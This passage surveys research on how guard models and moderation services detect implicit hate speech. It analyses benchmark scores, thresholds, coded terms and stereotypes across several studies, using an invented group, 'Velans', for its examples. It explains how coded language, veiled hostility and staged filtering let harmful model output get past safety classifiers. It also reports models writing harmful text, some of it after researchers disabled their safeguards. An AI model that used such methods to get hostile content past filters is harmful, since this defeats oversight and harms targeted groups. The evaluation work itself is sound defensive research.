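OpenAI's tests give good reason not to have the guard model write the notes from memory. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly without internet access. On questions about publicly known facts about people, it answered 30% correctly and 51% incorrectly. Neither test was about hate speech, but a model with this record could easily attach a false history to an unfamiliar name and then treat a harmless mention of the name as an allusion.

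Labelled examples are another form of background. When Ye and colleagues added them to the prompt, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 caught more hateful texts without profanity but misclassified more harmless texts with profanity. Qwen 3 8B's recall on the hateful texts rose from 0.64 to 0.85, while its accuracy on the harmless texts fell from 0.88 to 0.72. For Llama 3.1, recall rose from 0.57 to 0.84 and accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Llama Guard 3's recall rose less, from 0.58 to 0.67.

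### What developers' scores leave out

The Qwen team compared guard models on seven collections of English prompts and seven of English answers. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. The last row is calculated from the team's separate results.

| Guard model | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 70.0 | 65.9 |
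| Qwen3Guard (8B), better mode for each collection | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode throughout | 86.2 | 83.6 |

The Qwen team used whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each collection. If an operator had to use one mode for all prompts, Qwen3Guard would score about 86 instead of 90, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model. For answers, the choice of mode makes almost no difference, and Qwen3Guard keeps its lead.

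These averages cover weapons, drugs, self-harm and other subjects as well as hate, so missing implicit hate could have little effect on them. In Inan and colleagues' data, 1,909 of the 7,447 unsafe answers belonged to the category for violence and hate. If a tenth of those were implicit hate, a guard model that missed every one would lose less than three percentage points of overall recall.

None of the four developers reports recall on implicit hate in its main evaluations. Inan and colleagues give a result for violence and hate together, and the ShieldGemma team gives one for hate speech, but neither separates implicit from explicit remarks. OpenAI reports F1 scores of about 83% and 79–80% on two public datasets that cover several kinds of harm. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, but that test counted a text as correct only if the model applied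 every policy in the prompt correctly. For example, a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

OpenAI's technical report also gives figures for "non-violent hate", including 0.872 for the larger model. This is the share of the model's own answers that OpenAI's graders did not find unsafe when the model acted as a chatbot, not the rate at which it detects hate. OpenAI advises against using the model as a chatbot.

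Independent researchers have to fill the gap. Su and colleagues, for example, used SoftHateBench to measure how well guard models recognise soft hate. Broader comparisons show how much a verdict depends on which system is used.

### The same sentence, seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave identical sentences to seven systems. Three were moderation services, from OpenAI, Mistral and Google (Perspective). The other four were general language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The researchers built each hostile sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and usually an ending that encouraged hostility. This gave 7,668 sentences for each group and 958,500 in total. Positive and neutral sentences brought the collection to more than 1.3 million.

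Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' averages had a standard deviation above 0.2. The systems agreed more closely on insults based on race, gender and sexual orientation than on those based on education or class. For sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 to 0.943.

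Different systems' scores aren't on the same scale, so these gaps don't directly show how often the systems would disagree about blocking a sentence. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flags text scoring above 0.629, while OpenAI's flags text scoring above 0.40. If both services gave a text 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. An operator who switches services and keeps the old threshold may change what gets through without noticing.

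Some differences are too large for thresholds to explain. For positive sentences that contained racial slurs, especially slurs against black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. For praise of Ku Klux Klan members, Mistral's service scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored 0.03. Mistral's service seems to react strongly to the group's name, and OpenAI's to the sentence's friendly tone. Relying on tone would be risky with the remark about Velan drivers, which is demeaning but friendly in tone.

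Fasching and Lelkes call praise that contains slurs "implicit hate speech". But slurs are openly hostile words, so this test provides little evidence about metaphor, irony or argument. They acknowledge that their templates cannot reproduce coded language. They also gave the general models no definition of hate, to see what the models would do without one. A detailed policy might bring the verdicts closer together, but this experiment can't show by how much.

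*xList-Hate* cites work in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same content, and concludes that they don't apply a single, stable notion of hate speech. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) attribute differences between models to censorship as deployed rather than to safety alignment alone.

### One benchmark from ten collections

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, combined ten collections of human-labelled texts and reduced their labels to "safe" and "unsafe". On the 10% held out for testing, OpenAI's moderation service had a macro F1 of 0.77, Llama Guard 0.74 and ShieldGemma 0.61. The researchers' model, SafePhi, scored 0.89, but they had trained it on the other 90%. On a separate collection of tweets about hate, SafePhi scored 0.53 and Llama Guard 0.66, so SafePhi's advantage doesn't carry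 over to all new texts.

The result most relevant to implicit meaning comes from OffensiveLang, a collection of implicitly offensive texts. Llama Guard, OpenAI's service and SafePhi each had a macro F1 of 0.56, and ShieldGemma had 0.48. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a collection with equal numbers of offensive and harmless texts. On GPT-HateCheck, a set of machine-written tests for hate speech, the moderators averaged 0.92. A provider that tested its filter only on GPT-HateCheck would greatly overestimate its performance on OffensiveLang.

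The combined benchmark has noisy labels. The texts labelled unsafe include a tweet about eating yellow snow as a child and another reporting tear gas at a protest. The researchers classed every tweet about force at protests as unsafe, including the one about tear gas. A moderator that sensibly allows these tweets is marked wrong, so the scores of 0.77 and 0.74 probably understate how well the two systems identify harmful text.

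ShieldGemma's scores were low because Machlovi and colleagues put several policies into one prompt, whereas its developers had trained it to judge one kind of harm at a time, with a separate policy for each. The scores fell below 0.3, in some cases almost to zero, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass every such text. Machlovi and colleagues found that separate prompts gave more reasonable results. Their comparison is useful because it shows what happens when an operator uses ShieldGemma in a way it was not trained for, but it is not a fair test of the model.

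### Profanity as a substitute for meaning

Ye and colleagues sorted the REACT texts into four groups by hatefulness and profanity, then measured the share of each group that a system labelled correctly. The table gives averages for systems that received no examples and wrote no explanation. For hateful texts, the figure is recall.

| System | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profanity |
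|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Every system missed more hate when the text contained no profanity, while the annotators' agreement hardly changed. Llama Guard 3 missed 42% of the hateful texts without profanity. It did no better than Llama 3.1, a general model from the same family, and it raised far more false alarms on harmless texts with profanity. Ye and colleagues used the models' labels rather than their scores, so a lower threshold might have raised Llama Guard's recall, but with even more false alarms.

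Hate can be explicit without profanity. One of the texts, for example, declares that there is no place for homosexuals in Namibia. So recall on metaphor and irony could well be lower than the figures in the first column.

In another experiment, the researchers hid or added swear words in English texts. All the systems missed more hateful texts when the profanity was hidden. Adding a swear word to harmless texts caused many false alarms, and more with larger models. Llama Guard 3 changed its labels less than most of the other systems, which the researchers attribute to its training for moderation. But it did poorly on harmless profanity in REACT, which suggests that it may not be as consistent in other languages.

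The researchers note that hiding a word can also remove some of the hatred, so not every changed label is a mistake. The test with added words is less ambiguous, because adding a swear word to the end of "The train is late" does not make it hateful.

### Cost and delay

A guard model, unlike a keyword filter, runs the policy and the whole conversation through a neural network. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has about 120 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). After reading the input, a model needs to generate only one token if it gives its verdict first, but might generate several hundred, one after another, if it reasons before giving one.

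An operator who follows ShieldGemma's design and checks each answer against separate policies for six kinds of harm has to run the model six times per answer. Combining the policies would take less compute, but it can produce the near-zero scores that Machlovi and colleagues found.

Smaller models cost less to run and can score almost as well on average. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 82.0 on English answers, compared with 83.9 for the 8-billion version. The gap may be larger for implicit hate. Among the general models in Ye and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 8B had a recall of 0.64 on hate without profanity, compared with 0.74 for the 14B version.

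OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To limit the cost, it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the reasoning model in areas such as biology and self-harm. In such an arrangement, recall is

r = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of violating texts that the first stage selects and r₂ is the share of those that the second stage catches. If the first stage selects 60% of implicit hate and the reasoning model catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches only 54%.

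A subject filter works well for biology because dangerous questions about biology usually mention the subject. For hate, the first stage would have to select nearly every answer that mentions a group of people, and it would still miss "Our friends from the river have been round again". An operator could estimate what the first stage misses by also sending a random sample of the unselected answers to the reasoning model.

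OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoning model while the service continues to respond, and intervenes if the model flags the answer. This avoids the delay, but the user may already have read the answer. One version of Qwen3Guard addresses the same problem by classifying each token as the chatbot produces it, with a modest loss of accuracy. This works better for tirades, which are recognisable after a few words, than for implicit insults such as "For a Velan, she writes almost like an educated person". The opening words could begin an inoffensive sentence, and the user has read most of the sentence by the time the insult is clear.

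## Tests on text written by language models

Researchers test detectors on generated text by having language models write about groups of people and then labeling the results. The meaning of the detectors' scores depends on how the models came to write hateful text and who labeled it hateful.

### Statements without slurs

One of the earliest large collections is *ToxiGen*, for which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups. Roughly half the statements about each group came from hostile prompts and half from neutral ones, so the group's name alone doesn't help a classifier tell which statements are toxic, meaning harmful or offensive. In SBIC, the collection of Reddit and Twitter posts, a classifier can do well by reacting to the name, because more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people, for example, are toxic.

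A search using a word list found no profanity or slurs in 98.2% of the statements. Hartvigsen and colleagues call these statements implicit. This is a broad use of the word, because it would include "Velans don't belong here", which leaves the reader nothing to infer.

Each statement has the same label as its prompt, but GPT-3 didn't always follow the prompt. People checked statements from 125 prompts. Of the 63 from neutral prompts, 60 were harmless, but of the 62 from hostile prompts, only 42 were toxic. A perfect detector would therefore have a recall of about 0.68 when scored against labels like these. The researchers also generated a version of each statement that was meant to be harder to classify. Only 25 of the 62 hard versions from hostile prompts were toxic, so they may have been harder to classify partly because they were milder.

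Three people rated each of 792 statements to create a more reliable test set. All three agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. For 90.5% of the statements, a majority of raters thought a human had written them. Harm ratings did not differ significantly between raters imagining a human author and raters imagining an AI author, which suggests that readers don't excuse a demeaning remark because a machine wrote it.

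Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two existing classifiers on the rest of the collection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Test texts | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
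| *Latent Hatred* | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, checked by people | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Training on machine-written statements improved the classifiers' performance on human posts, but much less than on other statements from GPT-3. The classifiers probably learned some habits of GPT-3's writing as well as something about hate. A provider that tested them only on ToxiGen would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

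### A safety rate from a single detector

ToxiGen's prompts have since served to test models as well as detectors. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used them on DExperts, a method that steers a model away from toxic words while it writes. DExperts combines three models. One is the model that the provider wants to make safer, one has learned from harmless comments (the expert), and one has learned from toxic comments (the anti-expert). The probability of each possible next word is

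P ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

Surana and colleagues set α to 1.5. If the anti-expert gives a word four times the probability that the expert does, the word's weight falls to an eighth, because (1/4)^1.5 = 1/8.

One test applied DExperts to GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and used Perspective to score the results. DExperts reduced the share of continuations of ordinary web text with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen's prompts, 1.5% of continuations still reached that score with DExperts. Each continuation took about two seconds with DExperts instead of 0.2, and about 3.2 seconds on the ToxiGen prompts.

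Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is weaker against implicit hate than against explicit hate. This is plausible because the anti-expert was trained mainly on openly toxic comments. But they did not run GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts without DExperts, so the method may have removed most of the toxicity there or very little. The ToxiGen continuations could also be 50% longer, which gave the model more room to produce toxic text.

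The larger doubt concerns the scorer. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may struggle with implicit hate. Ye and colleagues measured its recall on hateful texts without profanity at 0.13. If its recall were the same here and all its flags were correct, the true rate would be

0.015 / 0.13 ≈ 0.12

That recall comes from other texts in several languages, so 12% is only an illustration. It shows how a method could appear to make a model 98.5% safe by replacing open insults with remarks the scorer misses.

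### Eight detectors and six models

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues collected 11,016 answers from six models and removed 3,178 refusals. Two specialists labelled each remaining answer, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.961 for GPT-4's texts but only 0.610 for those of OPT, an older model from Meta.

The researchers tested eight detectors on the remaining 7,838 texts. TweetHate was trained on 13 collections of tweets, and LFTW on posts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

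| Detector | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.892 | 0.808 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.896 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.845 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.774 | 0.867 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.895 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.724 | 0.858 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.814 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.760 |

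Every detector except TweetHate had higher recall than precision, so false alarms were more common than missed hate. All eight detectors did better on these texts than on human comments from Kennedy and colleagues' collection, where TweetHate scored 0.742 and Perspective 0.679.

These results are not enough to conclude that machine-written hate is easier to detect in general. Of the 3,641 hateful texts, 3,301 came from models whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, and the requests behind them were blunt. People who post hateful comments may be indirect to avoid a ban or amuse their friends, among other reasons, but these don't apply to a model responding to a plain request for something negative about a group. Shen and colleagues did not label the texts as implicit or explicit, so the recall of 0.867 does not show how many metaphors were missed, if any.

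The detectors relied heavily on particular words. Shen and colleagues masked one word at a time in 1,000 texts and measured how much each detector's score changed. "Gay" had the most influence on Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's service. Belittling words such as "inferior" and "weak" also ranked high, which is reasonable, but a group's name does not indicate whether a remark is hostile. Perspective's F1 accordingly varied by group, from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians.

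### Why Perspective did worse on GPT-4

Scores also depended on which model had written the text.

| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | Baichuan2 | Dolly2 | OPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.917 | 0.787 | 0.731 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.899 | 0.852 | 0.726 |
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.715 |

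Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.621 on GPT-4's. The errors suggest that it fell because Perspective wrongly flagged more harmless texts, not because the more capable model wrote subtler hate. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

GPT-4 contributed 726 harmless texts and 321 hateful ones. Perspective therefore passed about 336 harmless texts and wrongly flagged about 390. If r is its recall on the hateful texts, its macro F1 is

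½ × [642r / (321r + 711) + 672 / (1383 − 321r)]

The first fraction is the F1 for hateful texts and the second is the F1 for harmless ones. The result equals 0.621 when the recall r is about 0.98. The same calculation for GPT-3.5, with 1,079 hateful and 422 harmless texts, gives a recall of about 0.94. Perspective therefore caught a slightly larger share of GPT-4's hateful texts than of GPT-3.5's, and its score was lower on GPT-4's texts because it flagged harmless ones as hateful.

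Becker and colleagues reran Perspective on the same texts and got F1 scores of 0.933 for GPT-3.5 and 0.613 for GPT-4. The estimated recalls imply almost exactly the same scores for the hateful class alone, 0.93 and 0.61, so the estimates are probably close.

A small part of the fall in Perspective's score comes from the mix of texts. Harmless texts make up 69% of GPT-4's texts and 28% of GPT-3.5's, so false alarms affect the GPT-4 score more. If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates, it would have scored about 0.84 on GPT-4's texts. The rest of the fall, from 0.84 to 0.621, occurred because Perspective wrongly flagged a larger share of GPT-4's harmless texts.

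Shen and colleagues attribute much of this change to swearing, which appears in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. An example would be an answer that calls Velans "damn good engineers". To test whether swearing could explain everything, suppose that Perspective wrongly flags a share a of harmless texts with profanity and a share b of those without, whichever model wrote them. Then

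0.17a + 0.83b = 0.185

0.53a + 0.47b = 0.537

The solution is a ≈ 1.00 and b ≈ 0.02. Swearing could account for the whole change only if Perspective flagged nearly every harmless text that contained it, which seems too strong an assumption. On Ye and colleagues' texts, Perspective flagged just 5% of harmless texts with profanity, though perhaps at a different threshold. Swearing may trigger Perspective when it appears in the same sentence as a group's name, and GPT-4's profane texts may also have contained more swearing.

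Another explanation from Shen and colleagues is that GPT-4's texts were, by standard measures, harder to read, less predictable and more varied in vocabulary than GPT-3.5's. But if these differences had simply made the texts harder for Perspective to classify, it should also have missed more hate, and its recall did not fall.

The swearing is partly an artefact of the researchers' instructions to the models, which called for it. GPT-4 did not ordinarily swear when praising people, so Perspective's score of 0.621 is a poor guide to how it would have done on GPT-4's everyday answers. TweetHate's score fell by less than two points between the two models. Shen and colleagues conclude that current detectors perform poorly on hate speech from newer models, but their figures for Perspective support the narrower conclusion that it could not distinguish profane praise from abuse.

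### The same test with newer models

HateBench's six models are now old. Becker and colleagues repeated the test with newer models added, which left 10,953 texts after they removed refusals. OpenAI's newer moderation model had the highest F1 for the hateful class, 0.891, followed by Perspective with 0.835 and TweetHate with 0.824.

The ranking of these detectors is not very reliable. Becker and colleagues point out that OpenAI made both the top-ranked detector and GPT-5-mini, which judged the texts. If both misclassify a remark in the same way, the detector's error is counted as correct. On the original texts, which people had labelled, TweetHate was still slightly ahead, with 0.844 against 0.838. When Becker and colleagues checked 900 of GPT-5-mini's labels by hand, they agreed with 87.6% overall but only 64% for texts written by OPT.

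They also chose each detector's threshold to give the best F1 on the texts they were testing. An operator has to choose a threshold before knowing the right answers, so the published scores are somewhat higher than an operator should expect. TweetHate's F1 barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, while Perspective's dropped on either side of its best one. With the new thresholds, every detector except BERT-HateXplain wrongly flagged many texts about gay people, including one in which the speaker was glad to be gay. This did not happen with Shen and colleagues' thresholds.

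Recall is the share of hateful texts that a detector catches, so it can't be calculated for the OpenAI models that produced none. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts, more than any other model. Blunt requests for abuse can still produce test material, but only from some models.

### Coded terms in the request

A user might ask for a story about "our friends from the river", meaning Velans, without using any insult. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, built a test called DogBench from requests of this kind. They wrote 50 templates for speeches, editorials, jokes, stories and similar texts, some favouring the subject, some opposing it and some neutral. They filled the templates with 223 coded terms from a published glossary, which gave 11,150 requests. For comparison, they filled the same templates with 118 openly insulting terms.

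Ten models answered, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer endorsed or promoted a harmful attitude.

| Kind of request | Harmful answers, coded terms | Harmful answers, insulting terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role play | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |
| All | 16.70% | 3.83% |

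Requests for humour produced the highest rate of harmful answers with both kinds of term, but the smallest relative gap between the two. Coded terms roughly doubled the rate for humour and multiplied it by about 13 for opinions. The models often avoided endorsing an insult in an editorial, but avoided this less often in a joke. Liu and colleagues suggest that a playful setting leads models to treat harmful content as acceptable creative writing.

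The attitude built into the request also mattered. With coded terms, 21.25% of answers were harmful when the template favoured the subject, compared with 13.50% when the template opposed it. These figures roughly indicate how much of the harm came from the model adopting the user's attitude.

Larger models did no better with coded terms. The harmful rate was 16.78% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 19.75% with 70 billion. For Qwen2.5, it was 15.09% with 32 billion parameters and 15.99% with 72 billion. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at working out the hidden meaning and then write text that fits it.

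Two pairs of models are weak evidence for that. The samples may also be smaller than the number of requests suggests. For the only template that asked neutrally for an opinion, every model's harmful rate was 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%, which match 0, 1 and 2 answers out of 36. If each template had about 36 coded terms instead of 223, each model gave roughly 1,800 answers. In a sample of that size, chance could easily produce Qwen's 0.9-point gap but is less likely to explain Llama's three-point gap.

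### Whether the fourfold gap is real

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between 16.70% and 3.83% to safety training that concentrates on openly hostile language. This may well explain part of the difference, but the judge also applied different rules to the two kinds of term.

For coded terms, the judge received the hidden meaning, was told to look for implied harm, and could mark an answer as implicitly harmful. For insulting terms, it received neither a hidden meaning nor this instruction, and it had only one category for harm, though that category covered answers that justified or normalised a harmful attitude as well as open abuse.

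With coded terms, the judge marked 16.45% of the smaller Llama model's answers as implicitly harmful and 0.33% as explicitly harmful. With insulting terms, it marked 5.80% of that model's answers as harmful. Without the extra category for implicit harm, coded terms might have looked safer than insults.

Another difficulty is that a model may use a coded term innocently. The glossary includes "property rights", "public school" and "Federal Reserve". As with "inner city", some speakers use these phrases to hint at something hostile, but most people who write them are talking about ownership, education or interest rates. A chatbot asked for an editorial in favour of property rights will probably defend ownership, but a judge told to assume the hostile meaning may still find hostility in it.

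Inserting a different term into a template also changes the kind of request it makes. Many of the coded terms name a policy or an institution, which people can reasonably write an editorial about. An insulting noun usually names a kind of person, and an editorial "supporting" it would be odd as well as offensive. Some of the difference in harmful answers may therefore come from what the terms refer to rather than from whether their hostility is hidden.

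Liu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's on 500 answers and found 92.6% agreement. If the judge was wrong equally often on coded terms, and every error was a harmless answer marked harmful, the harmful rate for coded terms would fall from 16.70% to about 9%, still more than twice the rate for insults. Ordinary judging mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between coded terms and insults. But if the people followed the same rules as the judge, their agreement shows that the judge applied the rules consistently without showing that the rules were fair.

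A better comparison would use the same rules for all answers. It could also include ordinary phrases with invented hidden meanings. If the judge marked 10% of the answers about those phrases as harmful, more than half of the 16.70% could result from the judge's instructions.

DogBench is still useful evidence that models will write at length about coded terms in settings where they would avoid endorsing an insult. It did not test whether any detector caught the harmful answers. Nearly all the harm the judge found in the smaller Llama model's answers was implicit, which is the kind guard models and classifiers handle worst. A provider therefore could not assume its output filter would catch it.

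### Stereotypes spread over many answers

Tests that include models released in 2026 have found bias that may not appear in any single answer. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the model invented the rest. Three other language models then extracted facts such as the character's age, profession and income.

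The researchers looked for facts that occurred together unusually often. For a fixed fact a and an invented one b, they calculated

lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 4% of all main characters were drivers but 12% of Velan ones were, the lift from "Velan" to "driver" would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted the association as harmful if the median answer was 4 or more on a five-point scale.

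Every model had harmful associations, ranging from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and about 200 benign ones. Twelve of the 23 models gave Jewish characters jobs in finance disproportionately often. More capable models showed a weak tendency to have more harmful associations. Yet Claude Opus has scored 99.7% on BBQ, a question-and-answer test of social bias, so a model can evidently recognise a stereotype in a test question and still follow it when writing a story.

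An output filter that checks one answer at a time can't find these patterns, just as it couldn't with the driving jobs recommended to Velans. The number of associations also doesn't measure how often users encounter them, because a lift of 2 could mean a rise from 1% of characters to 2%, or from 30% to 60%. The raters judged pairs such as "Jewish" and "financial profession", not the stories, so a story that challenged the stereotype would still have added to the count.

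About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a provider that checked only English would miss many of them. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

Le Jeune and colleagues also had the models rate the associations. The models' ratings broadly followed those of the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overrated the harm of those about gender. Models from different developers shared these tendencies, so in tests such as DogBench, where one model judges another's answers, adding a second judge from another company might not correct them.

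The human raters all lived in the UK and might not recognise a stereotype from elsewhere. *SAFARI* (2026) draws its stereotypes from communities in four countries of sub-Saharan Africa and tests six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each test pairs a sentence that mentions a trait with one that mentions a group. For example, a model given "The thief bought a coat" should not conclude that "The Velan bought a coat", because that would treat the stereotype as a fact.

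All six models endorsed some of the stereotypes, in many cases more in English than in a language of the country concerned. The researchers suspect this is because the models often failed to produce meaningful text in the regional languages. A low rate of stereotyping in such a language may therefore reflect a model's poor command of it, and the rate could rise as the models improve.

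## Experiments that keep the hostile view and change the wording

A detector that catches 82% of the explicit posts in a collection and only 58% of the implicit ones may have no difficulty with implicit wording at all. Suppose it catches 90% of hateful posts about immigrants and 50% of those about Velans, however people phrase them. If 80% of the explicit posts are about immigrants and 80% of the implicit ones are about Velans, the two groups alone produce the gap:

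explicit: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

implicit: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Posts also come from different websites and express views of different severity. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025) presents these influences as a causal graph in which the platform affects a writer's motive, target and style, which together produce the post. Comparing posts as researchers find them therefore can't isolate the effect of style.

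The remedy is to take a hostile post, reword it, and keep the view and the target the same. If d is 1 when the detector flags a text and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of the wording over n pairs is

(1/n) × Σ [d(reworded post) − d(original post)]

Both texts in a pair express the same view of the same target, so neither the view nor the target can explain a difference in how a detector classifies them. The method fails if the rewording also softens the opinion, because a detector that doesn't flag the milder text may be right. This happens easily. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 reword 1,000 explicit tweets, only 375 remained after people checked the results for meaning.

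### HateCheck

Many of the tests in HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, instead keep the hostile words and change the view. The set has 3,728 short texts covering 29 "functions", each a particular thing a detector should get right. For example, a detector should flag "Velans are disgusting" but not "You have to stop calling Velans disgusting". Eleven of the functions contain only harmless texts, including reclaimed slurs, swearing at objects, and quotations of hate by people who condemn it.

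Röttger and colleagues tested encoder-based classifiers and two commercial services. These detectors often flagged harmless texts that reused hateful phrases, such as negated threats and condemnations that quoted an insult. A single score for a whole collection of texts would have hidden this pattern.

Language models have since become good at these tests. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.1% of HateCheck correctly in an experiment by Su and colleagues. But a HateCheck score is little evidence of how well a model detects implicit hate, because only one function covers it, with texts such as "Velans belong in a zoo". The sentences are also short and formulaic.

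*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 4,731 texts that sound more natural than HateCheck's, covering 24 of its functions and leaving out those about unusual spelling. HateBERT did worse on these texts than on HateCheck for 10 of the 13 hateful functions. Its accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points on three of them: hate that becomes clear only in a later clause, hate expressed by negating something positive, and hate phrased as a question. Jin and colleagues observe that many of the missed texts contain no slurs or profanity.

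HateBERT wasn't necessarily worse overall at telling hate from harmless text, because the gap between its average scores for the two grew from 0.28 on HateCheck to 0.41 on the new tests. Its average for hateful texts fell from 0.911 to 0.765, while its average for harmless texts fell further, from 0.633 to 0.356. These lower scores made it miss more hate but raise fewer false alarms. The two sets also don't contain matched pairs, since GPT-3.5 supplied new opinions as well as new phrasing.

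Jin and colleagues also tested a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly slur-free statements by GPT-3. This version labelled most of the texts harmless and had a macro F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version. A badly placed threshold might explain some of the gap, but training on implicit hate from one model did not prepare the classifier to detect it in text from another.

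### Three softer versions of each post

SoftHateBench, discussed earlier, comes much closer to the ideal experiment. Su and colleagues started with 4,745 hostile posts about 28 groups and produced three softer versions of each. These examples about the Velans show how the versions differ.

| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile post | – | "Throw the Velans out of our town." |
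| Argument only | A shared value and a claim replace the hostile conclusion | "A town may protect itself from people who raise crime. Velans raise crime." |
| Coded group name | An indirect phrase replaces the group's name | "A town may protect itself from people who raise crime. Our friends from the river raise crime." |
| Veiled hostility | A casual post with a disclaimer and a hint replaces the argument | "I take people as I find them, but it's funny which streets need more police these days." |

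Su and colleagues gave all 18,980 texts to twelve systems: three encoders, three small guard models and six general language models. The general models received a short instruction to label a text hateful if it contained, among other things, slurs, threats or advocacy of exclusion. The next table gives the percentage of texts that each of five systems labelled hateful. The last row is based on the majority vote of three annotators, who judged 500 examples of each softer version.

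| System | Hostile post | Argument only | Coded group name | Veiled hostility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| HateBERT (IMSyPP version) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| Average of all twelve systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
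| Accepted by annotators as soft hate | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

All twelve systems flagged fewer of the plain arguments than of the hostile posts, although the arguments still name the group. LlamaGuard3-1B caught most of the openly hostile posts but only six in a thousand of the veiled ones.

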